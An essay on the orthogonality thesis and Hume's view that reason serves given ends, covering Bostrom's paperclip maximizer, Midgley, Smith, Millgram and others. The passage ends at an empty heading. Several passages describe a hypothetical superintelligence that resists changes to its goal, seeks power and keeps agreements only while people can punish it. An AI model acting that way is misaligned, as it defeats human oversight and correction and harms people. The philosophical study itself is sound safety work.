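# The orthogonality thesis and the Humean view that reason serves only given ends

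## What the dispute is about

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in 2012 with artificial agents in mind. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held a similar view about people, that reason finds the means to what they want but does not determine what they want. Other philosophers reply that some aims are unreasonable for a given kind of creature, however cleverly it pursues them.

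The standard example in the AI version of the dispute is a machine whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes it as a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) that would resist any attempt to change that goal. He thought it might come about by accident, if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would then start turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. His later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) adds a machine that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever.

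Suppose the paperclip agent makes no mistakes of fact. It knows metallurgy, foresees that people will object, and understands that they need the fields and cities it is taking apart. It picks the available plan that yields the most paperclips. The dispute is about what, if anything, is wrong with its reasoning.

One answer is that nothing is wrong, because reason serves whatever ends an agent has, and this agent has served its end very well. This position is called instrumentalism. Bertrand Russell (1954) wrote in the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* that reason means choosing the right means to an end and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". An instrumentalist can still call the machine dangerous and want to switch it off. They could even find an error in its reasoning if, for instance, it melted down its wire-bending equipment for a few extra clips today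 and so lost millions later. But they deny that wanting paperclips above all else is itself an error of reasoning.

The other answer is that something is wrong, because a reasonable agent's aims must fit the kind of being it is. The British moral philosopher Mary Midgley held a view of this sort. In *The Objection to Systematic Humbug* (1978), she argued that we have to ask not only whether a person's aims are consistent with one another, but also whether they could belong to the life of a creature like a human being. The answer depends partly on the "given emotional constitution" of the species. She was writing about people and whether feelings matter to morality, not about machines. But she meant the test to cover any species a rational being might belong to, so it is fair to ask what it would imply for an artificial agent.

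### The terms

A final goal, or end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps to reach something else. Filling in a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everybody because, as Bostrom notes, it averts trouble that would get in the way of what people do care about. If the tax office abolished the forms, hardly anyone would go on completing them. A parent's concern for a child is usually a final goal, since most parents would go on caring even if it brought them nothing.

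The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people want to stay alive partly for its own sake, while the paperclip agent would protect itself only as long as its survival meant more paperclips. People also acquire new final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

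A belief should change when it fails to match the world, but a desire need not. If I find no milk in the fridge, I should stop believing there is some, but there is nothing wrong with still wanting milk, and I may go out and buy some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* draws this contrast between belief and intention, using the example of someone who intends to shop on Wednesday and does not abandon the intention on noticing that the shopping is still undone. Intention is closely related to desire but firmer, because a person can want to spend Saturday at the sea and also want to spend it at home, but intending one of them means having settled on a plan. Philosophers in this debate use "desire" broadly, for more or less anything in an agent that moves it towards an outcome, including loyalty to a tiresome friend as well as hunger. Bostrom allows that a machine might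 have nothing that works quite like a human belief or desire.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A burglar shows plenty of this skill when he works out when the family is away, which window has no sensor and how long the police take to arrive. The definition leaves out good judgement about what is worth doing, which many people would count as part of intelligence in the ordinary sense. Some writers use a separate word for that judgement. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), for example, defines intelligence as accepting a goal and optimising within it, and wisdom as questioning whether the goal deserves pursuit.

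Bostrom's use of "intelligence" has changed slightly. His 2003 paper defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and it listed "general wisdom" among those fields. Readers may therefore think a superintelligent paperclip-maker is a contradiction in terms, since no wise being would turn a planet into paperclips. He is very unlikely to have meant wisdom about ends, since the same paper describes the paperclip-maker. His narrower 2012 definition removes the ambiguity, and from here on this report uses "intelligence" in that sense unless otherwise noted.

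Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. A woman who wants to catch the six o'clock train and knows she will oversleep without an alarm fails at it if she does not set one. On a common reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she could correct this either by setting the alarm or by giving up on the train, because the requirement is only that her end and her means be consistent. Bostrom treats intelligence and instrumental rationality as roughly the same thing, which is adequate for most purposes. But the woman in the example had all the predictive skill she needed and did not act on it. Bostrom grants that an agent could be extremely intelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

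The two sides disagree about whether reason demands practical reasonableness, which means being sensible in what one aims at as well as in how one pursues it. Midgley gives the example of Peter, who has long feuded with a former friend, George. Both men accept that a common threat now makes it necessary to reconcile. The day before they are to meet, Peter spends an upsetting afternoon struggling with his spite, which he considers unreasonable. Midgley agrees with him, and says that if he gave way to it and brought everybody to ruin, he would be guilty of irrational vindictiveness.

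An instrumentalist can accept much of this. Peter wants peace as well as revenge, and revenge would deprive him of peace, so an instrumentalist can criticize his spite by appealing only to other things he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder example, in which someone's desire for leisure gives way to a professional success that matters more to them. The disagreement begins if Peter reworks his aims until all of them support revenge. Midgley would still call him irrational, unless he could somehow reconcile the new system with human needs. An instrumentalist would have no grounds for calling him irrational, provided that he has his facts right and pursues his revenge efficiently.

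Though silly, the example of the paperclip agent has proved useful because the agent has only one final goal. Nothing else in the agent can conflict with that goal, so any complaint about its reasoning has to be a complaint about the goal itself.

### Possible, irrational, likely

People who argue about the paperclip agent are often answering different questions, such as whether the agent is possible, whether it would be irrational, and whether AI training is likely to produce it. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

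The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. According to *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the space of possible designs includes an agent that makes paperclips because it wants paperclips. The claim is descriptive and does not imply that paperclips are as good a thing to want as anything else. Bostrom cautions in a footnote that even if nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

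People who agree that the agent could exist can still disagree about whether it would be irrational, because that is a question about standards. People do irrational things every day. When Midgley criticizes Peter, she assumes that he could give way to his spite, since otherwise there would be nothing to warn him against. Bostrom takes no position on whether a bizarre preference can be irrational. He needs only the weaker claim that someone who has one is not necessarily unintelligent. So a person can consistently accept the orthogonality thesis and think the paperclip agent deeply irrational.

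Calling a machine "irrational" is no reason for comfort, though. The LessWrong entry considers a machine powerful enough to build Dyson spheres, structures that would enclose a star to collect its energy. That machine would be just as powerful if we defined "intelligent" or "reasonable" to exclude it.

How likely an AI system is to have a particular goal depends on how people build it and how that process shapes it. Hardly anyone expects a system that wants to make paperclips. According to *Paperclip maximizers* (2022), a summary of another LessWrong entry, the example is used partly because nobody is likely to give a machine this goal, and partly because it carries so little emotional charge compared with curing cancer or winning wars. The serious worry is that a capable system might end up with some other goal that its makers did not intend.

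*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic", arguing that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more cautiously that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, then nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new system will not seek it.

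These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone can find the paperclip story far-fetched and still want a guarantee that nobody can give. Predicting disaster, however, requires evidence about real systems, beyond the lack of a guarantee. Bostrom sometimes goes beyond claims about what is possible, as when he says that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips than one with human-like values. That is a prediction about engineering, and it does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

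### Fit with oneself and fit with one's makers

An aim can fit the agent that has it, or it can fit the needs of the people who made the agent. Midgley's idea that aims should fit a creature can't be applied to machines without this distinction.

Fit with the agent means fit with its constitution, which is the lasting set of needs, emotions and social ties that belongs to its kind of life. Hunting mice suits both a farm cat and the farmer. If the family also keeps songbirds, hunting still suits the cat but no longer suits the household. Shutting the cat in a small cage would keep the birds safe but would be bad for the cat.

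Midgley's test concerns fit with one's own constitution, while people who worry about AI mostly want fit with human needs. The distinction is easy to overlook with human beings, because nobody designed them for a purpose. Fitting human needs also requires more than doing what the makers asked, since an AI that turned the planet into paperclips would fully meet a company's request for paperclips. The makers are also not always the right people to satisfy. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only a small group, such as themselves, instead of humanity in general.

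The difference matters for AI because showing that reasonable agents have aims that suit their own nature would not show that reasonable machines are safe. Even if Midgley is right that no reasonable human being could live for paperclips, what follows for a machine depends on what the machine is like. As Bostrom points out, an intelligent alien would be a product of evolution, and so might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if its species were social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. If the paperclip agent has no needs or attachments that making paperclips would frustrate, its aim might suit its own nature and still be catastrophic for everyone else. Midgley also takes over Kant's claim that a rational being has to be a social one, which would block this result if it held for machines.

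The orthogonality thesis also allows for benign goals. Bostrom observes that human beings are rarely willing slaves, but he finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt. A person with that single aim would probably have to suppress much of their own nature. A machine might have nothing to suppress, so its makers could get what they need without harming it. If it did have needs of its own, its service might confine it as a cage confines a cat. Either way, designers who want an AI to serve human needs can try to give it that aim directly, without first proving that reason would lead it there.

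The two kinds of fit would probably be closest in a machine copied in fine detail from a human brain. Bostrom thinks such a machine might inherit the motives of the person it was copied from, and so presumably many of that person's needs. He adds that the copying, or later improvements to the machine, could easily corrupt those motives.

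## What Hume said reason can and cannot do

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in deciding what someone does. He therefore thought that a hard decision is never a struggle between reason and feeling, though people often describe it as one. Mattey, in notes also titled *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces the view Hume was attacking back at least as far as Plato and names the Stoics as its most prominent defenders.

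Hume used "passion" more broadly than people do now. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he counts desire and aversion, grief and joy, and hope and fear among the passions that come directly from pleasure or pain. He used "reason" narrowly, defining it in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* as the discovery of truth or falsehood. Someone choosing between two jobs uses reason, in this sense, to find out about the pay and the hours, but preferring the shorter hours is not part of reasoning. Some of Hume's conclusions sound less shocking with this narrow definition in mind.

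### Why reasoning alone moves nobody

In modern English, Hume's argument about motivation runs like this:

1. Anyone who reasons is either comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or working out from experience what causes what.
2. Comparing ideas never moves anyone to act by itself. It affects what people do only by helping them judge causes and effects.
3. Working out causes and effects never moves anyone by itself either, because it makes no difference to a person who cares about neither the cause nor the effect.
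4. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.

Hume illustrates the claim about arithmetic with a merchant adding up his accounts. The merchant wants the total so that he knows what sum will pay his debt and let him go to market. If he did not care about debts or goods, knowing the total would not move him to act.

Causal reasoning works similarly. Someone with a toothache wants the pain to stop, learns that a dentist can stop it, and so wants an appointment. The reasoning gives the desire a new object, but the motivation comes from the pain. Hume does not assume that people seek only their own pleasure, though. He says that someone who suffers an injury may want the offender punished without any thought of pleasure or advantage.

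Hume then argues that reason cannot hold a passion back. Only an opposing impulse could do that. If reason could produce one, it could also move a person to act when no passion stood in the way, and he has just argued that it can't. So when someone who wants a third glass of wine stops at two, some other passion must stop them, such as dread of a headache the next morning. They used reason only to work out that the wine would cause the headache.

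The argument is valid, but a critic can reject its opening premise, that all reasoning is either mathematical or causal. In *Was Hume a Humean?*, Millgram (1995) asks why practical reasoning should not be a third kind. Nobody who believes in practical reasoning would grant Hume's premise, so the argument begs the question as a proof. It works better as a challenge to Hume's opponents to describe reasoning that would move someone who cared about nothing it mentioned.

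### Why a passion cannot contradict the truth

Hume's other argument concerns what passions are. He gives part of it in the section on motives and completes it in the section on morals:

1. Something can contradict the truth only if it represents things as being a certain way, since a contradiction is a mismatch between a copy and what it copies.
2. A passion represents nothing.
3. So a passion cannot contradict the truth.
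4. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood.
5. So a passion can be neither contrary to reason nor in agreement with it.

Hume says that his being angry no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. Anger therefore cannot be wrong in the way that a map is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none.

The weak point in Hume's argument is the claim that a passion represents nothing. People are angry with somebody about something, and someone who wants a persimmon wants that and not a pear. Millgram thinks Hume held the claim because of his theory of thought, in which ideas are something like mental pictures that represent things by resembling them. On this theory, a belief in a golden mountain differs from an idle fancy of one only in how vivid the picture is. Hume ranked memories, beliefs and imaginings by vividness, and Millgram argues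 that this single scale cannot also separate wanting from believing and imagining. Few philosophers now think that beliefs are vivid pictures, so those who still want Hume's conclusion need another reason for it. Most of them look for one in the different roles of beliefs and desires.

### The slave and the scratched finger

Between these two arguments, Hume writes his best-known sentence on the subject, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He means that people can find things out by reasoning but cannot learn from it what to care about. The sentence recommends no particular way of living, although out of context it sounds like advice to follow every impulse. A person who resists one impulse for the sake of something they want more is also obeying a passion. The words "ought only to be" are puzzling, since there seems little sense in recommending what could not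 be otherwise. Hume was probably aiming them at moralists who told people to subdue their passions until these conformed to reason.

Hume goes on to say that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to ...". He means only that this preference is not the kind of mistake reason can detect, because a preference is neither true nor false. He is not defending the preference, and he could consistently call it monstrous.

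His next two examples are less famous but clarify his meaning. He says it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so he was not claiming that reason favours selfishness. He adds that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one knows to be a lesser good for oneself to a greater one. This implies that reason does not require people even to look after their own interests, a view that many self-described Humeans would not accept.

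Hume does allow people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases:

- It rests on a belief in something that does not exist. A woman grieves for a brother she thinks has drowned, when in fact he missed the boat.
- It leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end, because they have misjudged cause and effect. A man who wants to get rid of a cold takes antibiotics, which do nothing against cold viruses.

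Even in these cases, Hume says, the mistake strictly lies in the judgement and not in the passion. He thinks the passion ends as soon as the person sees the mistake. For example, someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious stops wanting it once he is convinced that it won't.

Fear often goes away once the false belief behind it is corrected, but not always. Many people who know that a house spider cannot hurt them are still afraid of it. Their fear seems unreasonable, but Hume cannot call it that even in the loose sense, because it no longer rests on a false belief. He could reply that these people usually want to be rid of the fear, so it can be criticized for conflicting with something else they want. This reply would not cover someone who was content to be terrified of spiders.

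### Three views that bear Hume's name

Philosophers use "Humean" for at least two views that are easy to confuse, and it is not certain that Hume held either. The Humean theory of motivation is the psychological claim that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Instrumentalism is the normative claim that practical reason can judge means but not final goals. Hume's own position may have been more extreme than instrumentalism, because it is doubtful whether he thought reason could judge even the choice of means.

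Suppose the person with toothache wants the pain to stop, knows that only a dentist can stop it, has nothing against dentists, and still does nothing. An instrumentalist will call this irrational. Someone who accepts only the Humean theory of motivation can agree or disagree, because the theory implies only that if the sufferer does go to the dentist, some desire will have played a part. On the more extreme reading, Hume would find no error of reason.

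The best-known modern argument for the theory of motivation comes from the philosopher Michael Smith, in an article of 1987 called "The Humean Theory of Motivation". It relies on what philosophers call direction of fit, the contrast drawn earlier with the milk and the fridge: beliefs should match the world, while desires aim to change it. Smith explains the contrast by what each state disposes people to do. Faced with an empty fridge, they tend to lose the belief but keep the desire and act on it. His argument is roughly this:

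1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that disposes one to make the world fit it.
3. A state with that direction of fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

This repairs the weak point in Hume's argument about passions. Smith can admit that a desire for milk is about milk and still hold that, if the fridge is empty, the desire is not mistaken in the way that a belief that there is milk in the fridge would be.

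The most serious objection, which Millgram raises against Hume, is that a single mental state might both be guided by the world and guide action, as real emotions seem to do. A father who sees his small child beside a busy road is alarmed, and his alarm seems both to register the danger and to make him run. If his alarm is a single state, then what moves him is as much a belief as a desire.

Smith replies that one state cannot both vanish and persist when the person finds that things are not as the state represents them. The critic can answer that the father's alarm has two contents, since it represents the danger and also aims to change where the child is. Smith responds that a person can have one part without the other. A severely depressed parent might see the danger and feel no pull to act, which suggests that the seeing and the pull were always separate states. Critics doubt that such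 a parent still sees the danger in the same way. The disagreement remains open, partly because it is hard to say what would count as seeing it in the same way.

Even if Smith is right, his argument does not show where desires come from. A smoker might conclude that smoking is foolish and so come to want to stop. A desire would then motivate the action, as the theory of motivation requires, but reason would have produced that desire. Smith came to argue that fully rational people would converge on many of the same desires, which an instrumentalist has to deny. Yet Millgram cites Smith's article as a plain statement of instrumentalism, which shows how easily the theory of motivation is confused with instrumentalism.

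### Whether Hume was an instrumentalist

For most of the twentieth century, philosophers assumed that Hume was an instrumentalist. In 1995 Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram both argued that he recognised no rational requirement to take the means to one's ends, and so was not an instrumentalist.

*Hume and Practical Reason* (Kong 2013) sets out Hampton's argument that any theory of instrumental reason has to allow for people who are irrational because they have an end but lack the motivation to pursue it. Calling them irrational, she argues, means holding them to a standard that applies whatever they want. Hampton thinks Hume saw this and rejected the standard. In her words, the point of his view is that "there are no rational standards of action". On her reading, he was more consistent than his modern followers, who keep the standard for means while claiming to do without any such standards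 for ends.

Millgram starts from the conclusion of Hume's arguments, that reason alone never produces action. If Hume had wanted to show that means-end reasoning is the only legitimate kind of practical reasoning, he would have needed a different conclusion. Millgram says that, on Hume's view, a person makes no mistake if they want a ripe persimmon, remember that the corner market has none, and still want to go there to get one. Nor does someone who wants the persimmon that is on top of the refrigerator, has no reason to leave it there, and feels no inclination to fetch it. Most people do adjust their desires to what they learn, and Millgram points out that organisms that do so are likely to fare better. But Hume's arguments don't allow this to be a requirement.

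Defenders of the usual reading point to the word "alone" and suggest that Hume may have meant only that means-end reasoning needs a desire to start from. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs something to start from, so this would not distinguish reasoning that leads to action from other reasoning.

The text gives Hampton and Millgram good support. In the section on morals, Hume imagines a man who wrongly expects a distant fruit to taste pleasant and then chooses the wrong way of reaching it. Both errors are false beliefs, and Hume says no other error can ever enter into our reasonings about actions. If he had thought it a mistake of reason to know the right means and not take them, this was the obvious place to mention it.

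In *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, Radcliffe (1997) argues that Hume was an instrumentalist. She thinks his critics take their idea of instrumental reason from Kant, who held that reason commands anyone who wills an end to will the necessary means. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that this command cannot hold without further requirements to adopt certain ends. Radcliffe denies that instrumentalism requires such a command. On her account, practical reasoning begins with a motivating passion, reason supplies information about means, and the process ends in a new motive, so reason has a practical function without issuing commands.

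Hume can also criticise the person who ignores the dentist without calling them irrational. Radcliffe points to a passage where Hume describes a man whose skill in business got him out of great difficulties. Hume says he admires the man's prudence, although he has no personal stake in it, because through sympathy he shares the satisfaction it brings the man. Neglecting one's own ends would then be a defect of character.

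Much of this dispute is about what counts as "practical reasoning". If practical reasoning must be able to show that people are irrational, Hampton and Millgram are probably right that Hume's account excludes it. If it is enough that thinking about means regularly changes what people are moved to do, Radcliffe is right. None of the three thinks Hume believed that reason chooses final goals.

Other readers think Hume gave reason something close to that job. John Rawls, in his *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy*, treated Hume's account of deliberation as purely a description of how people deliberate, not how they should. Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality*, argues that Rawls's own analysis counts against this reading. Rawls saw that deliberation, as Hume describes it, can make a vague desire definite, schedule conflicting desires, and weigh final ends that cannot all be satisfied,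 besides correcting false beliefs. Tasset thinks that weighing liberty against security, for example, goes well beyond finding means, and that Hume does this kind of weighing when he discusses the right to rebel.

Tasset shows that, on Hume's account, people deliberate about their ends as well as their means, but he does not quite show that reason settles the outcome. Hume says that when motives conflict, which one prevails depends on the person's general character or present disposition. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, had already examined the passages that seem to offer a test for rational ends and concluded that they offer none. Piper does not welcome this result, which leaves Hume unable to call the aims of the billionaire Howard Hughes irrational in his last years, when he lay drugged in a dark, dirty room, cut off from human contact, watching old films over and over.

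In *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, Dorsey (2008) offers a way for Hume to criticise people's motives. He separates reason, the faculty that discovers facts, from reasons, the considerations that count in favour of doing something. Hume denied that the faculty can find fault with a passion, but that leaves open whether something else can. In his essay on the standard of taste, Hume said that some people respond to art better than others because they have more practice, make better comparisons and are free from prejudice. Dorsey argues that Hume meant this standard to cover motives too. A desire to rob a bank could then be criticised in much the same way as a preference for a bad poet over Milton.

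A passage in Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) poses an obvious difficulty for Dorsey. Hume writes that a man will say he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Dorsey replies that Hume is explaining why people act, not what would justify their actions. On that reading, the passage supports the Humean theory of motivation but leaves open whether a desire can be bad. The reply is fair, but it attributes the criticism of ends to something in human nature other than reason.

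### What Hume draws from human nature

Hume thought that people mistake some of their passions for reason because they hardly notice feeling them. These calm passions, as he calls them, include benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children and a general desire for what is good. A parent who saves money every month for a child's schooling may feel no emotion while doing it and may think of it as simply rational. Hume would say that the parent acts out of affection for the child. He describes strength of mind as the habit of letting the calm passions prevail over the violent ones, which he says nobody manages all the time.

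In Midgley's example, Peter spends an afternoon struggling with his spite before making peace with George. Hume would say that Peter's settled wish for peace is contending with a violent resentment. Hume could admire Peter for overcoming the resentment and think badly of him if he gave in, but he could not accept Midgley's claim that the spite itself is irrational.

Moral judgement has a similar source. Hume argues that morality moves people to act and that reason alone does not, so moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone. He asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find only certain motives, thoughts and passions in it, and will not find the vice until they notice their own disapproval. To call the act vicious is to say that "from the constitution of your nature" you feel blame when you consider it. Hume adds that nobody blames a young oak for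 overshadowing and destroying the tree it grew from, although the bare relations are the same as when a child kills a parent.

An opponent can object that a child who kills a parent knows what it is doing. Hume answers that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. This is not very convincing, since knowing that one's victim is one's parent seems relevant in itself. He could still insist that the fact would not move an observer who had no feeling about it.

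The feelings that matter most here depend on sympathy, which for Hume is the capacity to come to feel what others feel. We sympathise more with people who are nearby, related to us or like us, but our moral judgements vary much less. Someone may be far fonder of a kind neighbour than of an equally kind stranger who died two centuries ago, but not think the neighbour a better person. Hume explains, in a passage Tasset quotes, that people "fix on some steady and general points of view" when they judge character, and set aside their own situation. Rawls greatly admired this idea, though he took it to be another piece of psychology.

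People often need a good deal of reasoning to reach the general point of view. Hume says in the *Enquiry* that they must often draw distinctions, make comparisons and establish facts before they can have the right moral feeling about something. This reasoning corrects and extends people's existing concern for others, but it could not create that concern in somebody who had none.

Hume tested his account on a character he called the sensible knave, who knows that society needs rules about property and promises and generally keeps them. But he breaks a rule when he can profit greatly from it without getting caught or doing society much harm. Hume admitted that it would be "a little difficult" to find an argument that would satisfy such a man if he wanted one. If his heart does not rebel against breaking rules in this way, he will probably do it.

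Hume adds that knaves are the greatest dupes, because they give up a character they could be at ease with in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Dorsey reads this as a criticism of the knave's taste. On his reading, the knave has a reason to be just, even a self-interested one, though nothing in him responds to it. An instrumentalist would have to say that honesty would suit the knave only if he wanted different things. Tasset suggests a more practical answer, designing institutions with penalties so heavy that cheating is not worth the risk. That should deter knaves who might be caught, but Hume was worried about those clever enough to know when they won't be.

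### A mind without sympathy

The knave may still have a heart that could rebel, but in "The Sceptic", an essay that Dorsey quotes, Hume describes someone who has no sympathy for others or wish for their esteem. The essay's speaker calls this person "entirely incurable" and does not know what arguments could reform him. Hume wrote the essay in the voice of a type of philosopher, so it may not give his own opinion in every line, but this passage fits closely with what he says about the knave.

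A mind that was never human might lack sympathy altogether. Hume comes close to discussing such a mind when he argues against philosophers who thought that moral truths bind every rational being, including God. He says they would have to show both that such truths exist and that knowing them must influence every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways. The second is needed because "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He thought nobody could show it by argument alone, since people learn what causes what only from experience.

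On this view, a very intelligent mind without sympathy could know everything people know about cruelty. It could predict which acts they would condemn, perhaps better than they could themselves, and plan around those predictions. That an act would hurt somebody would matter to it only if the hurt helped or hindered something it already wanted. Better reasoning would make it more effective but not kinder. Even if Dorsey is right about the standard of taste, that standard would only give people a basis for condemning such a mind. Hume based the standard on what human beings have in common, and it is not clear why it should give reasons to a mind that shares none of it.

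Such a mind might still keep its agreements while it needed people's cooperation or feared their punishment, but its restraint would depend on how much power they had over it. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are too weak ever to make people feel their resentment. He says humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but the rules of justice would not apply to them. If the stronger party also lacked humanity, the weaker would have no protection.

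A mind that lacks sympathy could still be concerned for others, however. Hume lists benevolence among the instincts that nature has planted in human beings, and nothing in his arguments prevents a mind from caring about people's welfare directly, without sharing their feelings. He claims that reasoning would not have produced that care, but he does not show that a highly intelligent mind is likely to lack it. By his own principles, people can learn whether intelligence and concern for others tend to go together in a given kind of mind only by observing minds of that kind.

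## What the orthogonality thesis claims

Hume was writing about what moves human beings, while Bostrom makes a weaker claim about every possible agent. In Bostrom's words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis shows how intelligent an agent is and the other shows its final goal, each point represents a combination of the two. Bostrom thinks that an agent could exist with nearly any of these combinations.

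When Bostrom says that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal could "in principle" exist, he means that we can describe such an agent without contradiction. This claim needs only one possible agent for each combination. *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that some designs can pursue only a signal they receive, such as a reward, and nobody could easily adapt them to care about making huge diamonds out in the world. These designs are not counterexamples as long as some other design could have that goal.

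### What "more or less" leaves out

Bostrom gives three kinds of exception to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold very complex motives. A thermostat, for example, could not want to restore a forgotten composer's reputation. An agent may also need some processing power to connect its goals to its decisions. A sentence about world peace in a file the agent never opens is not one of its goals. Lastly, an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

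In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, which he thinks is false if taken literally. Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any final goal, with two kinds of exception. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who would like it to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent. An agent that took twenty years to check what it wanted could hardly act intelligently. His thesis covers only highly intelligent agents because it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

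An agent's goal does not have to be achievable. Armstrong thinks an intelligent one could try to disprove a basic law of logic, though it would soon realise that this meant proving classical logic inconsistent. *Orthogonality Thesis* holds that an agent can pursue a goal only as well as the goal allows. Even for an enormous reward, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, and an agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no better.

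The thesis becomes empty if its defenders add too many exceptions. A commenter on *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. It would pay a little for each swap and end up poorer, with the drink it started with. Defenders tend to say that the thesis was never about such preferences. The commenter worries that "any goal" will come to mean any goal that a powerful agent can have, which would make the thesis true by definition. A fair reply in the same discussion is that the arguments that rely on the thesis still work if it covers only agents without circular preferences, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

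In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher asks why, if low intelligence rules out some goals, high intelligence shouldn't rule out others. The reason would have to be something that comes with intelligence, such as insight into which goals are foolish, rather than a lack of memory. The main objections to the thesis are attempts to identify it.

### Why Bostrom chose intelligence over rationality

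Bostrom states the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers count good judgement about ends as part of rationality. Derek Parfit, for example, thought that certain patterns of concern for one's own future would be irrational in themselves. Bostrom replies that someone with such a pattern of concern could still be an excellent planner.

He prefers the thinner notion because he wants to predict what different kinds of system would do, and a system's power does not depend on whether philosophers would call it reasonable. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) similarly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They point out that if two agents in the same environment have conflicting goals, the much more intelligent one will usually win.

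Danaher calls Bostrom's move a dubious definitional game. He suspects that skill at planning would itself stop someone from keeping the preferences Parfit describes. He is right that a definition cannot settle this. If good planners always lost their strange preferences, the thesis would be false even in Bostrom's sense of "intelligence". The definition only clarifies the question, and Bostrom needs an argument to answer it.

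### The argument from planning

Bostrom's main argument is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Set out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. To be intelligent, in Bostrom's sense, is to be good at predicting the results of different plans and at finding plans whose results score highly by the agent's own standard.
2. The results of a plan do not depend on how anyone scores them.
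3. A method for finding high-scoring plans can work with any standard the agent is able to apply.
4. So an agent could be equally intelligent whichever standard it used.

*Orthogonality Thesis* supports this with a story about aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. They would still grow food and eat, since they couldn't make paperclips if they starved. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions and could answer them the same way.

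Decision theory gives a simple model of such an agent. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent adopts the plan:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

Here P is probability, U is utility, and Σ means we add up the results for all possible outcomes. The agent adopts the plan with the highest total.

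Suppose that plan A has a 0.9 probability of producing 100 paperclips and plan B has a 0.1 probability of producing 500. Otherwise each produces none. For an agent whose utility is simply the number of paperclips:

EU(A) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

EU(B) = 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0 = 50

The agent picks A. Putting a minus sign in front of the utility function makes each paperclip count as a loss. Plan A then scores −90 and plan B scores −50, so the agent picks B, which produces fewer paperclips on average. If it could do nothing, it would choose that instead. The probabilities and the method of choosing are the same as before.

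The same method works with less tidy goals. An agent might care only about having at least 200 paperclips, and assign a utility of 1 to outcomes where it has them and 0 to all others. Plan A would then score 0 and plan B 0.1. This agent also picks B, because only B gives it any chance of success.

Armstrong points out that the thesis would be trivially true if engineers built an AI on this model and wrote the utility function themselves, because they could choose any function they liked. But neural networks, evolved programs and human beings do not have a separate utility function that somebody could replace.

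### What the example assumes

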